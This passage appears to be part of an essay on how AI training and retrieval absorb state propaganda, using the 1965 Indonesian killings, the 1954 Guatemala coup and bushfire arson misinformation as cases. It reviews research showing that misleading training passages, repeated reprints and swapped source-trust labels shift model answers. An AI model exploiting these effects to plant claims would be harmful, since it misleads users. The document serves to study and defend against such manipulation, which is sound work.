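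Corrections also have to address the right part of the claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts reported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu tested the effects of the wrong number and the wrong legal wording separately. When training passages gave the right number but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the model's answers asserted arson arrests. None did when the passages gave the inflated number with the correct legal wording.

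A text on Indonesia that corrects the death toll but still repeats the army's claim that popular anger caused the killings would have the same flaw. A model trained on it would learn the army's explanation along with the more accurate toll.

### Weighting documents at retrieval

Retrieval systems usually rank documents by how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this similarity by a fixed reliability score for each type of source:

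score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s),

where q is the question, d the document and s its source type. They set λ by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text.

They tested the method with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. The number of misleading documents in the top five fell for four questions and stayed the same for four. It rose from one to two for the other two questions, one on cancer screening and one on the effectiveness of treatments. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon think the new scores had pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which made room for misleading ones. Ten questions are too few to show how often this would happen.

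The method has a more basic problem with state propaganda. Suppose someone asks how the Indonesian generals died, and every document matches the question equally well, with a similarity of 0.80. The published values of λ would then produce these scores:

| Document | Source type | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian's journal article | Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Army newspaper, with its owner identified | Government | 0.90 | 0.72 |
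| Same newspaper, with its owner unknown | Established news | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Report of the people's tribunal | Organization report | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Blog post that quotes the autopsies | Blog | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Identifying the army as the owner raises the newspaper's score. Scoring government sources higher is reasonable in medicine, where most of them are health agencies, but wrong for a government's account of its own killings.

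A fixed score also fails when a reputable newspaper prints a planted story, because the score applies the paper's general reputation to every article. A newspaper could be right in 95 of 100 stories and still print whatever officials told it about a covert operation. Its reports on that operation would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the system would rank them as highly as its baseball results. The score needs to depend on the subject and date as well as the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a similar point with Drugs.com, which is more credible on medicines than on films, and note that no such ratings exist at scale. Historians could write them for a few well-studied campaigns, for example by giving *Angkatan Bersendjata* a very low score on the PKI from October 1965.

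Letting the model decide how much weight to give each source is also risky. The training experiments gave no sign that models favour a claim because a state issued it, but they do favour state claims when the retrieved text shows its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting details about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. That preference makes sense when a civil registry gives a date of birth, but it would also favour a ministry's version of a massacre.

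Models often switched to a less credible source's claim when it was repeated, which is worrying for archives full of reprints. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. The method would help against reprints of a planted story, but it would also preserve the preference for governments.

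Labels can distort a model's verdict even when meant only as background. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence labelled as high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. The swap changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts by Qwen3 models. Su and colleagues argue that because labels can be wrong or outdated, they should affect only a model's confidence and its decision to search further, not its verdict.

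That rule is too strict for propaganda. If an army newspaper is the only evidence for a claim, learning who owned it is a good reason to change the verdict from "supported" to "not enough information". Most of the changed verdicts were switches to or from "not enough information". Complete reversals, from "supported" to "refuted" or back, are much harder to justify, and they made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test.

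A developer could also have the model rate each retrieved document's trustworthiness before answering. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised one model's TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19. A note with specific facts, such as who owned the newspaper and what the autopsies found, gives the model more information than a trustworthiness rating does.

### Keeping period texts in separate models

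Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain date. Because such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, historians can use it to study the vocabulary and assumptions of a period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all of it from digitized books published between 1700 and 1913.

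Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, can correctly name the US president in 1936. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern additions from the texts. In post-training, they limited each example answer to words from a period passage plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They then measured how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1913, while those of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed fairly level. Excluding later knowledge also reduced TypewriterLM's general ability. It got 43.3% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern model.

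Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did the same for Polish with 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918. The models are small and cost about $104 to train. Searching for text from after 1918 produced some false alarms, including a nineteenth-century encyclopedia that seemed to mention 1989 because the OCR program had misread 1289. The models reproduce the prejudices of their sources, including antisemitic statements. They also lack the press holdings of Polona, the national library's digital collection, which blocked automatic downloads when Kocur was gathering texts.

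None of these three models covers Guatemala in 1954 or Indonesia in 1965. The closest is a family of small models that Luo and colleagues mention, trained on digitized American newspapers with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. Comparing versions with cutoffs before and after the 1954 coup might show how the American press changed the way it wrote about Guatemala. But these models were not built for conversation.

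A period model for late 1965 would probably reproduce the Gerwani story as fact. Building one would also not stop ordinary chatbots from learning the story from later textbooks and websites.

### Rewriting the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage. He also asked users of his social network, X, to supply "divisive facts" for the training.

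xAI released its next model, Grok 4, less than three weeks later, which was hardly enough time for a rewrite on that scale. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok with roughly 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. That is a much smaller project than the one Musk had announced, and it adds a new reference work without replacing the old ones.

Rewriting can work on a small scale. Tian and Rizoiu trained some models on the misleading bushfire posts and others on corrected versions of the same posts. The first group presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, and the second in 3. But they were correcting a single claim and could check it against a police statement. A model rewriting millions of documents would have to rely largely on what it had already learned, which may be the army's version. In 1985, even a careful rewrite that followed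 the leading historians would have deleted the accurate claim that Árbenz sympathized with the communists.

Critics objected mainly to the power this would give one company. The AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose hero's job is to rewrite old newspapers. The comparison is fair, but the plan would do damage even if the company had good intentions. If one model rewrites ten independent accounts, they become common-origin reports, and their agreement no longer confirms anything. The rewrite would also remove inconsistencies such as Suparno's confession, which a model could easily delete as an error because it contradicted everything else in the paper.

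A developer who wants to correct texts should therefore keep the originals, publish each change with the evidence for it, and let others compare the two versions. Corrections made this way are in effect annotations, and archivists have much more experience annotating texts than correcting them.

### Correcting the description and keeping the document

Archivists regularly revise catalogue descriptions without altering the documents they describe. The Society of American Archivists' standard for such descriptions asks archivists to be clear about what they know, what they don't know and how they know it. It also asks them to document their own actions. Much recent work of this kind has replaced offensive terms for groups of people, but the same procedure suits covert propaganda. A revised record for the British newsletter could look like this:

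| Field | Original description | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Kenjataan2* ("Facts") | Unchanged |
| Creator | Indonesian patriots abroad | Information Research Department, British Foreign Office |
| Presented as the work of | No entry | Indonesian patriots abroad |
| Evidence | No entry | British government files in the UK National Archives |
| Reliability | No entry | Issue 20 blames the PKI for massacres that the army and its militias were committing |
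| History of the record | No entry | Date and author of the revision, with the earlier description attached |

Keeping the false attribution in its own field is useful because readers may search for it and because the disguise was part of how the newsletter worked. Keeping the earlier description guards against abuse, since a state archive could also use redescription to spread propaganda. If it added "PKI" to the name of the 30 September Movement in every record, for instance, readers could see who had made the change and on what grounds.

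The main difficulty is scale, because archivists usually describe a whole newspaper or collection at once, and a planted story may be a single article in an otherwise honest paper. Archivists could start with the known cases, which would be manageable. For example, probably only a modest number of articles covered the arms that the CIA planted in Nicaragua, and the State Department's 2003 volume provides the evidence for a note on each.

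Such notes are likely to help more at retrieval than in pretraining. Warnings did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' model from learning plausible claims, whereas the models in Guan's test made good use of a source's track record when they could read it. For the notes to help at retrieval, archives would have to put them in the same file as the text, and developers would have to pass both to the model. It would be technically simple to add a field for a historian's note to a collection like the Boston newspaper dataset.
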